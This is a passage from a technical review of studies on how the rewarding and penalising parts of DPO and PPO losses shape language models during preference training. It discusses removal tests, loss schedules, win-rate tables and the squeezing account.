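One possible explanation for the opposition is the sampling rule. For PPO, the researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. In the dinner example, this rule leaves *pasta*, *rice* and *soup*, and raises *pasta*'s share of the samples from 70% to 75%. Pushing samples up regardless of their reward would therefore make *pasta* more likely, and pushing them down would make it less likely. Because the endpoints consist of the final model's most likely tokens, the positive part could score above zero and the negative part below zero even if the rewards were random. A run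 with random rewards would show how much of the opposition the sampling rule explains.

The earlier version also reports a slightly negative score for PPO's full loss. Taken literally, this means the average update moved the model away from the answers it ended up giving. But the exact one-step changes must add up to the total change in endpoint loss, which normally falls because a model assigns its own most probable answers a higher probability than its predecessor did. Either the endpoint loss rose over this run, which is possible if the model became less certain in general, or the scores did not capture part of the change. The scores are plain-gradient estimates at widely spaced checkpoints, and in the earlier version they exclude the 2% to 3% of PPO batches with the largest gradients. Comparing the sum of the scores with the measured change in endpoint loss would be an easy check.

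Other work supports the exploration interpretation somewhat but doesn't confirm it. *EntroPIC* (2025) offers a proof that training only on right answers lowers entropy and training only on wrong answers raises it. This agrees with many experiments, but it can't hold when both kinds of training have the same average update, so the proof must depend on further assumptions. Tang and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model trained only on wrong answers did worse on its training reward than one trained only on right answers, but better on validation problems. This is consistent with the idea that penalties keep a model from fitting its early successes too closely.

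### Removing a part while its score is negative

Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO works better without a part of the loss while that part is moving the model away from its final answers. On Pythia-2.8B, one run left out the negative part for the first 3,000 steps, and another continued from step 6,000 without the positive part. The win rate fell in both cases. It is the share of prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, on which a judge model prefers the new answer to that of the model before DPO. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. The researchers conclude that each part acts as a regulariser in the phase when it moves the model away from its final answers, keeping the other part from going too far.

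The PPO tests sorted tokens by the absolute size of their advantages instead of by sign. The third with the largest absolute values had a negative average advantage, and the middle third had a positive one. Both groups scored below zero, and dropping either one made the results worse or training less stable.

These results show that the score is a poor guide to what should be removed, for a reason that is already known from research on training data. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, point out that adding up gradient products treats the steps as if they were independent, whereas a change to one step alters the gradient at every later step. They found that such estimates become less accurate as training continues. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) derives the missing factor.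 A change made at the first step reaches the end of training multiplied by

$$\prod_{k=1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_k H_k)$$

where $H_k$ is now the matrix of the training loss's curvature at step $k$. In a direction where $\eta_k H_k$ is always 0.01, the change shrinks to 13% of its size over 200 steps. Where it is always −0.01, the change grows sevenfold. Removing a part for thousands of steps also changes the final answers, so the old endpoints no longer mark the destination of the new run.

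The removal tests therefore don't contradict the scores, but they only weakly support the regulariser reading, because DPO might do worse without half of its loss at any stage. Finding out whether the score adds anything would require comparing these runs with runs that drop the same part while its score is positive.

### Schedules for the negative part

Wang and colleagues went on to vary the strength of the parts during training. In the earlier version, controlled DPO uses the loss

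$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[(1-\lambda)\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\lambda$ stays at 0 until a chosen step, rises steadily to 1 and then remains there. When $\lambda = 0$, this is finetuning on the preferred answers with a weight that fades as they become likelier. At $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ it is DPO with half the usual $\beta$. At $\lambda = 1$ only the rejected answer is left, and the loss is that of NPO apart from a constant factor. It is no surprise, then, that performance usually got worse as $\lambda$ neared 1, since NPO without a retain loss can also ruin a model.

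There are two variants for reinforcement learning. Controlled PPO weakens the updates on tokens with the largest advantages, or on those in the middle third. Hybrid PPO periodically weakens all penalties by a fraction $\tau$ and then restores them. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
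| Controlled DPO | 79.9 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| PPO | 56.0 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Controlled PPO | 57.8 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| Hybrid PPO | 56.9 | 61.2 | 57.0 |

The same changes to GRPO raised Gemma 4 E4B's score on 300 tool-use prompts from 85.9 to 87.2 with the controlled version and 87.4 with the hybrid.

The gains for controlled DPO are large on two of the three models, but they are hard to reconcile with the removal tests. Leaving out the negative part early lowered the win rate, and so did leaving out the positive part late. Controlled DPO leaves out the negative part at first and gradually reduces the positive part later, yet it beats ordinary DPO. The gradual transition may matter, or the first phase may just supply finetuning that the baseline lacked. The models had been trained on a different dataset, UltraChat, before DPO, so UltraFeedback's preferred answers were new to them. Finetuning on those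 answers first and then running ordinary DPO, with $\beta$ at its usual value and at half that value, would separate these effects from the schedule.

The PPO gains are small, and the researchers call them modest. They are many times larger than the variation between runs, but that variation doesn't include sampling error from the choice of benchmark prompts. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a single win rate near 56% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although some of this error cancels when both methods are compared on the same prompts. The paper also says in one place that the baselines had the same tuning budget as the new methods, and in another that they ran with standard settings.

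Hybrid PPO is the strangest case. In all three settings shown for Qwen3-1.7B, $\tau$ is 0.01, which weakens the penalties by at most 1%. It is hard to see how so small a change could raise a win rate by four points. For Llama 3 8B, the settings shown weaken the penalties by 50% to 99%, although the paper recommends keeping $\tau$ small.

Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, uses the opposite schedule. It starts reinforcement learning with extra weight on penalties for likely tokens in wrong answers and on rewards for unlikely tokens in right ones, then lowers both weights to normal. Keeping the extra weight for too long led to collapse. Doubling the weight on right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones, so a schedule for the negative part is hard to distinguish from one for the positive part.

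### How much of the squeezing account survives

Wang and colleagues accept that the squeezing effect occurs in single updates and in training on penalties alone. They object to the claim, which they think Ren and Sutherland imply, that it also explains whole runs of DPO or PPO. However, most of their results are compatible with the one-step arithmetic. On-policy penalties mostly take probability from tokens that are already likely, which roughly matches the opposition seen under PPO and GRPO.

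The exchange of roles in DPO may also be consistent with squeezing. Early in training, the outputs that squeezing favours can differ from the model's final answers, and the negative part would then score below zero. By the end of training they nearly match, so the negative part would score above zero even if the negative updates still worked the same way.

The result for prompts from the training dataset is the hardest to explain by a squeeze. The squeeze should be at least as strong there, since the contexts resemble those in which training pushed outputs down, but the negative part had no clear effect at any stage. The gain that Ren and Sutherland measured for the most likely tokens doesn't resolve this, because it combined the effects of both parts and may have come partly from the positive updates. Endpoint probing could test for a squeeze directly if it targeted the model's current answers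 at each checkpoint instead of its final ones.
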